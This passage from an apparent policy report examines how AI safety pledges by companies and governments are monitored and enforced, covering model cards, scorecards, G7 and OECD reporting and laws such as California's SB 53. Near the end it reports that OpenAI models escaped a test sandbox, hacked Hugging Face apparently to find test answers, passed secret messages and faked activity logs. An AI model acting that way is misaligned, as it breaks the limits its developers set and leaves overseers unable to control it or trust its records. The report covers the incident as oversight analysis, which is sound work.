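Outsiders can also put pressure on a company by pointing to a specific promise it has broken. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable models available, without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. At Seoul, Google had promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment. It had also promised the White House that it would publish a report on each significant new model. Journalists noticed the missing model card within days.

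| Date in 2025 | Google's response | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | It tells Fortune that a report is "forthcoming" | 8 |
| 3 April | Its head of product for Gemini says there is no card because the release is "experimental" | 9 |
| 16 April | It publishes a card with a brief section on safety | 22 |
| 28 April | It publishes a 17-page version that mentions outside testers without naming them | 34 |
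| 29 August | TIME reports that Google has named several testers | 157 |

Google's excuse that the release was experimental was weak, because it had already offered the model to all its free users. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, argues in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google broke the spirit of the first Seoul promise and the letter of the second. The first charge is doubtful, because that promise is about testing before release, and Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that Google said it did test. The second charge is stronger, because Google would not tell Fortune in April whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part.

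PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their representatives, and 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 names, asked Google DeepMind to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and state for each model who had tested it and when.

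Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments. It named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said it had also shared the model with the AI Security Institute, but only after the release. That was worse than a missing document, because a government institute can't warn anyone before a release if it receives the model afterward. Google had taken nearly five months to answer the question Fortune had asked in April.

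The letter can't have caused Google to publish the model card, which had appeared four months earlier. Press questions may have sped up publication, but Google said from the start that it would publish the card. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool that February, and it did so without a letter from parliamentarians. By late August, xAI still hadn't published one for Grok 4, released in July. The attention did get Google to say who had tested Gemini and when the institute got access. But TIME reported no timeline from Google for future safety reports, though the parliamentarians had also asked for one.

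### The pledges to pause

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. It singled out version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and asked the company to reverse the change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

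OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced their changes, but the institute put four companies' changes side by side, which made them look like an industry-wide retreat.

There is little sign that Anthropic reversed its position. It put a new version of its policy into effect on 8 July, the day after Axios published its article, but that was much too soon to be a response. In November, Zinner was still quoting Anthropic's refusal to commit unilaterally.

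A company's conduct can also be better than its written pledge. OpenAI loosened its rules in April 2025 but still shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The panel's evidence only went up to 3 June, so its grades could reflect the looser rules but not the decision to shelve Astra.

### How an index puts pressure on a company

Studies of an older index, Ranking Digital Rights, give a better idea of how scoring might work. Launched in 2013, it grades large technology and telecommunications companies on their privacy and free expression policies. The project says it has helped create a "race to the top" and that investors increasingly cite its data in shareholder proposals.

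There is moderate evidence that the index changed what companies disclose. *From Statistics to Stories* (Kogen, 2024) draws on an evaluation from 2018, when the index ranked 22 companies. Fifteen had discussed their preliminary results with the project. Of the 12 company representatives Kogen interviewed, eight said their companies had changed their public disclosures in ways the index recommended.

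So companies do respond, at least in what they publish. But Kogen relied on what company representatives said, and those who agreed to an interview probably cared more about their score than those who did not. Kogen was also studying how campaigners use an index, not how much it changes companies, and calls the extent of its influence unclear.

Kogen also interviewed 14 civil society organisations. In Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements* (2022), Kogen explains that an index helps campaigners get into the news. Journalists often see campaigners as biased, and a rigorous score makes their claims more credible. Scores also save journalists some of the work of finding out who is misbehaving, and different groups can pick out the figures that suit their cause.

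Press coverage of the AI Safety Index fits this account. The headline of Kulp's (2025) Fortune article, *It's 'kind of jarring'*, named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for earning some of the worst grades possible. A letter grade fits in a headline more easily than 100 indicators do. However, xAI and DeepSeek both fell from a D to an F in the following edition, so bad publicity is not enough to make every company improve.

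Many of the groups Kogen interviewed hardly used the Ranking Digital Rights data. Seven knew the index and thought it highly relevant, but had used it at most superficially. Small organisations did not feel able to analyse the more than 10,000 data points in each edition. They wanted the project to write the stories for them, but it did not have the staff. The Gemini campaign was easier to run because it needed only a release date and a missing document.

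The pressure from public scores can also fade. Ranking Digital Rights did not evaluate the largest platforms for three years. After evaluations resumed, World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) reported that companies' progress on transparency had stalled and in some cases reversed. The gap may have contributed to this, but AI companies also became less transparent in 2025, even though the Stanford team had scored them the year before.

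### Customers, laws and staff

Demand from business customers is the most convincing rival explanation for the high scores. The top three companies in the 2025 Stanford index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and testing. IBM advertises its Granite models on this basis. But customer demand doesn't fully explain the scores, because Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

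Regulation probably had little effect on the 2025 scores. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers scored 11.2 points higher than those that had not, but the code came out midway through the scoring. Wan and colleagues expected an EU requirement to publish summaries of training data to increase disclosure in later years. The effects of the law and the index are hard to separate, though, because Bommasani helped write the code and, according to Wan and colleagues, the first index influenced the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. Even if companies ignore an index, it could affect them later by giving legislators a list of things to require.

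The influence of staff is the hardest to observe. Companies set up internal processes to prepare their 2024 reports, and a ranking may help employees who already want their company to be more open persuade its lawyers. But the same employees may also have persuaded the company to take part, in which case they would explain both its participation and its higher score.

Companies also have strong reasons to disclose less. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and companies see their computing power as a competitive advantage. Anthropic told the Stanford team that its information on 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index ranked in the middle, fourth to eighth. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

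To separate these causes, researchers would need to follow more companies for longer, using the same indicators throughout. Kelley and Simmons could do something similar for human trafficking because they had data on many countries over many years. The Stanford team has scored only six companies in all three rounds, and it changed most of the indicators before the third.

### Does a high score mean a safer company?

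Critics object that scores reward companies for publishing documents, regardless of what the documents reveal. A company gets a point in the Stanford index for disclosing its risk thresholds, even if those thresholds allow a lot of risk. Kogen raises a similar worry about Ranking Digital Rights, which checks whether companies tell users why they removed a post but does not judge what companies should remove. A company with harmful rules could gain legitimacy by explaining them clearly.

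The AI Safety Index has this problem too, but to a lesser degree. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, and much of the evidence is what companies publish. However, the panel can also consider what companies do. It considered Meta's whistleblower policy reasonable as written, but found that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. A yes-or-no indicator for having a policy would not have shown this. But outsiders can't check the panel's judgement as easily as they can check whether a document exists. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

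Wan and colleagues reply that transparency is a means to other goals, since outsiders can't hold companies accountable for practices they don't know about. They also made the 2025 indicators stricter because earlier rounds had given points for useless disclosures. They answer companies' fear of helping thieves by arguing that a developer can describe its security in enough detail to earn the point with little or no loss of protection. Anthropic and Google both earned it, although they cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

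This is a good defence of publishing the index, but the total score still doesn't measure safety. IBM's 95 points partly reflect that it has less to protect. It said its Granite model cost about $10 million, and a model on that scale is unlikely to pose the severe risks the Seoul commitments were about. The individual indicators are more useful. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. Only three, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

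## Who checks whether governments keep their AI safety pledges?

Scorecards such as the AI Safety Index grade companies. Governments made promises at the same summits as those companies, but no comparable index seems to cover governments. Volunteers at the University of Toronto score a few of the promises that leaders make at G7 meetings, but they have rarely scored one about AI safety. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, collects companies' reports on the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, but it does not verify them.

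### Promises specific enough to check

Much of what governments agreed at Bletchley was too general to check, but a few promises from Bletchley and later meetings named something that would exist if governments kept them. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), leaders also agreed that coordinating research is important. The G7 promises in the table, except the one made at Trento, come from the list in Kirton's *G7 AI Governance* (2025).

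| Promise | Where and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Support a shared scientific report on advanced AI | Bletchley, November 2023 | An interim version appeared in May 2024, the full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026 |
| Develop a way to monitor use of the Hiroshima code | G7 ministers, Trento, March 2024 | The OECD launched a reporting form in February 2025 |
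| Cooperate on AI safety science | Seoul, 21 May 2024 | Government AI institutes formed a network, which first met in November 2024 |
| Develop proposals for shared risk thresholds, for discussion before the next summit | Seoul, 22 May 2024 | The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared thresholds |
| Create a brand for organisations that report on the code | G7 leaders, Apulia, June 2024 | The OECD lists such organisations under a "HAIP Brand" |
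| Deepen coordination between national AI institutes | G7 leaders, Apulia, June 2024 | Unclear, because leaders set no measure of coordination |

Governments mostly kept the promises they could meet by publishing a document or setting up a group. The promise to develop shared risk thresholds mattered more for safety, because without common limits each company sets its own. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British government said countries had agreed to develop these thresholds for the first time. It said they would cover when a model's abilities could pose "severe risks" without safeguards, such as by helping with chemical or biological weapons or evading human oversight.

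But countries had only set themselves the "ambition" of developing proposals to discuss before Paris. Officials could have met that by circulating a draft in private, and outsiders would not know whether they had. By the summit, governments no longer agreed even on much broader points. Kirton recounts that the United States and Britain rejected the closing statement, which 62 countries, the EU and the African Union accepted.

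The promise to cooperate on safety science is also hard to track because counting institutes doesn't show whether their work has changed. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US government renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. To learn whether the work changed along with the names, a monitor would have to compare budgets, staff and published tests from before and after.

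### How the G7 Research Group keeps score

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has published compliance reports every year since 1996. Its analysts choose priority promises from each summit, recently 20, and look for public evidence of what the seven governments and the EU did about each one. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing too little or acting against the promise. The group then converts the average to a percentage:

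(average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

A government that only partly keeps each of its promises averages 0, which converts to 50 percent. On a 2024 promise about AI and work, France scored 0 and the other seven members scored +1, for an average of 0.875, or 94 percent.

The table lists the AI promises the group has scored. The first four results come from Kirton, the fifth from Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, and the last two from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*.

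| Summit | Promise | Compliance (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote retraining for new jobs | 75 |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Explore ways to share AI research and good practice | 100 |
| Cornwall, 2021 | Try to rally partners around a "human centric" approach to AI | 94 |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100 |
| Apulia, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters equal opportunities at work | 94 |
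| Kananaskis, 2025 | Keep funding programmes that help small businesses adopt AI | 88 |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI to improve energy systems and supply chains | 88 |

The first four scores average 92 percent, compared with 78 percent for G7 promises on all subjects. Kirton, who directs the group, concludes that governments do at home what G7 leaders promise together, but the evidence is too limited to support that. Kirton counts 57 promises that leaders made about AI from 2018 to 2024, and the average covers four of them. None of the seven promises in the table is to test advanced models or limit what developers may do. Kirton wrote the paper for a round table that Amazon Web Services helped organise, though the compliance reports receive no direct funding.

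Leaders have also promised less about safety over time. Kirton counts 21 of 24 AI commitments in 2018 as addressing risks, but only eight of 47 in the 2025 leaders' statement on AI. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, noted that that year's discussions mostly left out the governance of leading AI models.

The G7 partly returned to the subject at Evian in June 2026, where the heads of several AI companies joined a working session, according to the G7 Research Group (2026). Leaders also said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how advanced AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). A monitor could at least check whether those officials publish an assessment.

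### What earns full marks

The group's scores measure activity more than results. For the 2024 promise on AI and work, Rudolph and MacKellar required at least four "strong actions" for full compliance (+1), such as funding research or setting up retraining programmes. One to three strong actions earned partial compliance, as did several weak ones, such as attending meetings or voicing support. A government could earn full compliance by funding four programmes, even if AI made work less equal. It could also get credit for programmes it would have funded anyway.

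Vague promises are the easiest to keep. All eight G7 members got full marks for a 2024 promise in which they "reiterate" their commitment to a two-state solution for Israel and Palestine. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave 100 percent to all 20 members it assessed, including China and Russia, for keeping a promise to promote cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". Governments can keep such a promise even when they disagree on most questions about AI.

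The Toronto scores still carry some information. Average compliance fell from 92 percent for the 2024 summit to 80 percent for 2025. The US score for the 2024 promises fell from 95 to 75 percent between December 2024 and May 2025, during which the government changed. The lowest score for 2025, 31 percent, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. That promise may have been harder to keep than most, but a missing roadmap is also much easier to notice than a discussion that never took place.

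### The OECD's forms

G7 governments made more effort to monitor companies than themselves. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that after their ministers met in Trento, they asked the OECD to find ways to monitor voluntary use of the Hiroshima code. Any eligible organisation can fill in the resulting questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

The first version of the HAIP questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. They covered how an organisation identifies risks, manages them and keeps its systems secure, what it publishes about its systems' limits, who is responsible for governance, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it supports, and how it promotes wider human interests (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*).

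Twenty-five organisations filed reports in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as a South Korean preparatory school and three organisations with fewer than ten staff. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages. Anthropic's has ten pages and Microsoft's has 60, according to a table compiled by Bogen and colleagues, which makes it hard to compare the two companies. Meta, xAI and Nvidia are not on the OECD's list of filers, although Meta signed the New Delhi commitments, whose signatories were expected to report progress this way.

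According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible place, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The organisation must attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD may remove it from the HAIP Brand page if its conduct does not match its report. That is a reasonable penalty, but someone outside the OECD would first have to discover the mismatch.

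The answers would be hard to check in any case. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. Companies described their red-teaming, but rarely gave error rates or other results. This was partly because many of the form's questions asked whether an organisation did something, but not for details. Bogen and colleagues want reports to state which parts an independent auditor has checked, who did the audit and what they found.

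### Did the organisations that promised to file do so?

The OECD launched a second version of the form in May 2026. It is simpler for small companies and has separate questions for organisations that build models and those that use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, and the OECD (2026) encouraged them to file by 1 September. Of the 55 named in its announcement, about 20 were on its list of filers with a 2026 report by 19 November. OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere were among them, while Amazon and Mistral were not. The true figure could be slightly higher if some filed under another name.

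This is a small promise, and some of the others may still keep it, since the September date was not a strict deadline. But outsiders can check it in an hour because both lists are public. The comparison also shows that a pledge does not reliably predict who will act. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT all filed, though the announcement did not name them.

Organisations are also supposed to report at least every 12 months, but at least nine of the 25 that filed in 2025 had not filed again within that time. The OECD may delist late organisations. A yearly count of those that have dropped out would make the list more useful.

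### How WPS monitors followed up pledges

Governments also announce commitments on women, peace and security at special events, and monitors have tried several ways of following them up. In April 2019 Germany, Britain and UN Women invited pledges ahead of the twentieth anniversary of Resolution 1325. PeaceWomen, a programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), analysed what 65 speakers said. The most common promise, made by 35 of them, was to write, revise or carry out a national action plan.

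PeaceWomen's *Call to Action on 2019-2020 Commitments* sets out the full list, which grew to include 64 states. Germany held a follow-up event nine months later, and PeaceWomen published the updates that states gave beneath their original pledges. This simple layout is very useful, because a reader can see whether the update answers the promise:

- Belgium had promised a meeting with civil society about its national plan, and reported one with more than 80 people.
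- Bosnia and Herzegovina had promised to attend an international network's meetings regularly, and admitted missing one.
- Albania had promised to seek more women in its armed forces, and reported that women made up 18 percent of them. It described a "positive trend" but gave no earlier figure.
- Afghanistan had promised to involve women in its talks with the Taliban. No update appears under its name.

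PeaceWomen could establish what each state had promised and whether it had answered. It had no independent evidence that the answers were true, and WILPF, which ran PeaceWomen, had made a pledge of its own. Some pledges also contained little that was new. Australia's included ten full-time gender advisers its defence force had already appointed.

Another set of pledges concerned the Security Council, where the presidency passes to a different member each month. Ireland, Kenya and Mexico agreed to prioritise the WPS agenda during their presidencies in late 2021, and eight more members later joined them. Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, reviewed the first year in *Women, Peace, and Security*. It found that the participating members had invited 78 women from civil society to brief the Council in 13 months, compared with 41 who briefed it in all of 2019.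 The extra month can't explain a rise that large, and anyone can check the number because the briefings are on the public record.

Members had also promised to follow up on these women's recommendations. Security Council Report found that most had no systematic way of doing so, and that only some systematically asked UN officials to include gender analysis in their briefings. These promises were harder to track because much of the work happens in private conversations and negotiations. Members most clearly kept the pledge that was easiest to count, which was to invite the women. They may have put more effort into it because it was visible, or sending an invitation may have been easier than acting on the advice.

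Commitment 2025 went further by involving a monitor from the start. Its 13 governments, led by Finland and Spain, worked with the Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security to track progress. George and colleagues confirmed that all 13 had national action plans and counted how many of the plans covered newer subjects. Eleven discussed extremism, nine discussed climate change, and five discussed online and other technology-related violence against women.

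But a subject's inclusion in a plan is weak evidence that a government acts on it. Britain, a member of the group, counted as having a plan even though its baseline study and monitoring framework were unpublished. Most of the Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security's other findings are worldwide, such as the doubling of women's share of ambassadors and parliamentarians over 25 years, so they can't show whether any of the 13 kept its word. The institute also depended partly on two of the governments it was tracking, Finland and Spain, which supported the research.

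### Promises with no text to check

PeaceWomen at least had a published list to start from, which some recent AI pledges lack. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

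Without a written text, nobody can say what would break the agreement. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer switches on a system that picks its own targets. It is also unclear whether "military decisions" include defending a ship against missiles, where a person may have only seconds to react. A written agreement would still be hard to verify, because both armed forces keep their systems secret, but the two governments could at least hold each other to the same wording.

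A June 2026 executive order called for companies to give US officials access to the most capable models before release, under a voluntary testing framework. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Some secrecy is justified, since detailed test results could help people misuse a model. The government seems to have less reason to withhold which companies take part, how many models officials have tested, and whether any company released a model before the tests were finished. These facts would not reveal how to build a weapon, and without them outsiders cannot tell whether the framework is operating as intended.

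### What the Manchester Compact would need

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments have not yet negotiated the compact, so they could still make its commitments checkable.

Independent checks would be the easiest part to measure. Each government could promise that a named body will test every model above a defined capability level before release and will publish the date it received each one. Outsiders could compare those dates with the companies' launch dates. That comparison would have shown at once that the UK's AI Security Institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

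Disclosure needs more careful wording. Suppose each government promises to publish the serious incidents that companies report to it, and a monitor calculates:

incidents published ÷ incidents reported to the government × 100

A government that publishes 15 of the 20 incidents companies report scores 75 percent. If it discourages reporting and publishes all five incidents it receives, it scores 100 percent, although the public learns about ten fewer incidents. The Compact would therefore also need a common definition of a serious incident and a rule on when companies must report one. Monitors would need to search press reports and court records for incidents that governments had missed.

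Human oversight is harder to define, as the US-China understanding shows. Governments could list the decisions that a person must approve individually, such as the use of lethal force, and those where a person only needs to be able to stop the system. They would also have to say whether the Compact applies to their armed forces. "Beneficial use" should probably be left out of any scoring, because almost every government could find four strong actions to report.

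The Compact should also name its monitor, set the date of the first review and have each government record its existing practice before it signs. Without that record, a government could take credit for tests it was already running, much as Australia did with its gender advisers.

The main objection to precise terms is that they will put governments off. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and the United States and Britain would not sign even the general statement in Paris. Britain could offer everyone a broad text, with a measurable annex for those willing to accept it, as Finland and Spain did when they gathered a smaller group for Commitment 2025. A Compact with only the broad text would attract more signatures, but the G20 Research Group might well give every member a score of 100 percent for it.

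## What changes when a promise becomes a legal duty?

One view is that voluntary pledges matter mainly as a first draft of the law. Companies or governments agree on what counts as good conduct, and a legislature later makes it compulsory. The United States did this for women, peace and security in 2017, and California did it for AI safety frameworks in a law that took effect in January 2026. Both laws set stricter requirements for writing and publishing plans than for what the plans must achieve.

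### An American law on women, peace and security

The U.S. *Women, Peace, and Security Act of 2017* required the president to publish a government-wide strategy within a year and another four years later. Each strategy had to include measurable goals, timetables and a monitoring plan. Each relevant department had to say what it would contribute, including money. The president then had two years to report to Congress on the strategy's progress. The State Department, the aid agency USAID and the Pentagon also had to train relevant staff.

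Most national action plans that Hamilton and colleagues scored were weak on funding, so a legal duty to state each department's contribution was an advance. But Congress left much of the rest optional. The president "should" support women's peace organisations and train women negotiators, and officials "may" set guidelines for consulting local women. Appiagyei-Atua similarly distinguished strong verbs from weak ones in Resolution 1325.

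Lawmakers weakened some of the wording to win support from both parties. The Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security (2018) noted that an earlier version of the bill had a firmer requirement on women's participation in American-funded police training abroad. In the final version, the institute wrote, the president only has to "encourage" more women to take part. This overstates the duty, because Congress listed it among the things the president "should" do.

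The Act names no outside auditor, so the president evaluates the government's own work. It also has no penalty for noncompliance. The first strategy was due by 6 October 2018, but the White House (2019) produced it eight months late, in June 2019.

### What the statute preserved

On 29 April 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he had ended the Pentagon's WPS programme. He called it a "Biden initiative", although Congress had passed the WPS Act during Donald Trump's first term. In the same announcement, he said the department would carry out "the minimum of WPS required by statute" and try to end the programme in the next budget (McBrien, 2025). McBrien had also seen a memorandum from the military's Joint Staff that cast doubt on Hegseth's claim that troops hated the programme.

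Hegseth could have cancelled a purely voluntary plan outright, but the law forced him to concede that some of the work would continue. He could not go further without Congress, and Roll Call (2025) reported that he planned to fight the programme through Congress's annual spending process. The State Department told PolitiFact that its own part would continue.

But the law requires little. The Pentagon must ensure that "relevant personnel" receive training "as appropriate", and the department can largely decide who is relevant and what is appropriate. Congress did not set a number of gender advisers, a budget or a share of women in any post. Read literally, the Act also required only two strategies, the second due in 2022, so by 2025 Hegseth faced no deadline for a new one.

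A government that wants to do more than the minimum can use such a law to organise the work. If a later government is hostile, the law protects only what Congress spelled out, here mostly documents and training.

### How California made frameworks binding

In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the California Legislature said it was building on voluntary practice. It noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

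The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those whose yearly revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it manages models used only inside the company. It must also "comply with" that framework. Companies promised this at Seoul, but no court could enforce the promise. In California, a company that fails to comply now faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

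Under a rule like California's, a company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and say how far outsiders took part in them. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model. That delay would be a violation for any model the law covers, and Google could not have avoided the violation by calling a public release experimental.

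The law doesn't set a safety standard that frameworks must meet. A company can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also doesn't require companies to hold back a dangerous model. Companies can choose whether to include a promise to do so in their frameworks, but a company that includes one must keep it while the framework is in force.

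Outsiders also get less information than the state does. Companies send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. From 2027 the office will publish yearly figures on incidents, but these will be anonymised and added together, so a monitor can't use them to check a particular company.

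Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the law sets up no routine inspections. A California State Assembly committee had added a requirement for yearly outside audits of whether companies followed their own frameworks, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not include it. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and stopped the public from seeing assessments of internal models.

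### New York and the European Union

New York passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. While the bill awaited her signature, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that two matching state laws would be harder for the federal government to override.

Federal preemption is a real threat to SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (The Star, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has argued against giving Congress exclusive authority over AI, citing its past gridlock on the subject.

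The EU's AI Act gives developers duties that don't depend on what they have promised. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can do this. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, implement it and report to the Commission's AI Office.

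The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes escalating powers to demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out that refusing a request for information, answering it misleadingly or blocking an evaluation is an offence in itself.

| | WPS Act (US, 2017) | SB 53 (California) | AI Act (EU) |
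|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | The president and federal departments | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced |
| What they must publish | Two strategies | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A summary of training data |
| Must they follow their own plan? | No explicit duty | Yes | They must address serious risks whatever their own plan says |
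| Who can check | Congress, using the president's own reports | The attorney general, without routine inspections | The AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Highest penalty | None | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ greatly in size. For a hypothetical company with $20 billion in yearly sales, 3 percent is $600 million. To reach that amount, California would have to prove 600 violations, each serious enough for the maximum penalty.

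### The first complaint that a company broke its own framework

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute, whose outcome depends on a few words in OpenAI's framework.

OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.

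OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It has no definitive test for this ability, so it had used substitute measures, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model lacked the ability. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

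The Midas Project has the better argument on procedure. Even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have changed the framework before the release and published its reasons, as SB 53 provides. Instead, it explained its reading in the safety report, interpreting its own rule just when the rule became inconvenient. That doesn't prove a violation, because OpenAI may have meant all along that both conditions had to apply.

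SB 53 gives a company a defence if it makes a false statement about its compliance in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it gives no such defence for failing to follow the framework. If a court decided that the safeguards were mandatory, OpenAI's sincere belief that they were not might reduce the penalty but would not obviously excuse the failure.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. So making the framework binding let outsiders make a more serious accusation, but gave them no way to get a court to rule on it, because only the attorney general can bring the case. The public can't tell whether officials rejected the complaint, are still examining it or never looked at it.

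### The hack that companies may not have had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off, in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had connected it to the test.

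KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the escape. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" in the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt.

The answer is less certain than KQED suggests, because one kind of incident requires no injury. A company must report a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. Mission Local later reported METR's finding that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like deceiving the developer, but the company is the first to judge whether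 it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 was stricter than SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the hack they publicly called for a stronger SB 53.

Bonta could act without a stronger law. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September in a formal investigation into the hack, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In mid-November he sued. The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public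 nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the accusations as deceptive safety claims and public nuisance.

Neither accusation requires a law specific to AI, since states have long been able to sue companies that deceive or endanger the public. A voluntary pledge may carry no penalty of its own, but a company that falsely tells the public it is keeping one can still get into legal trouble.

### Europe's first investigations

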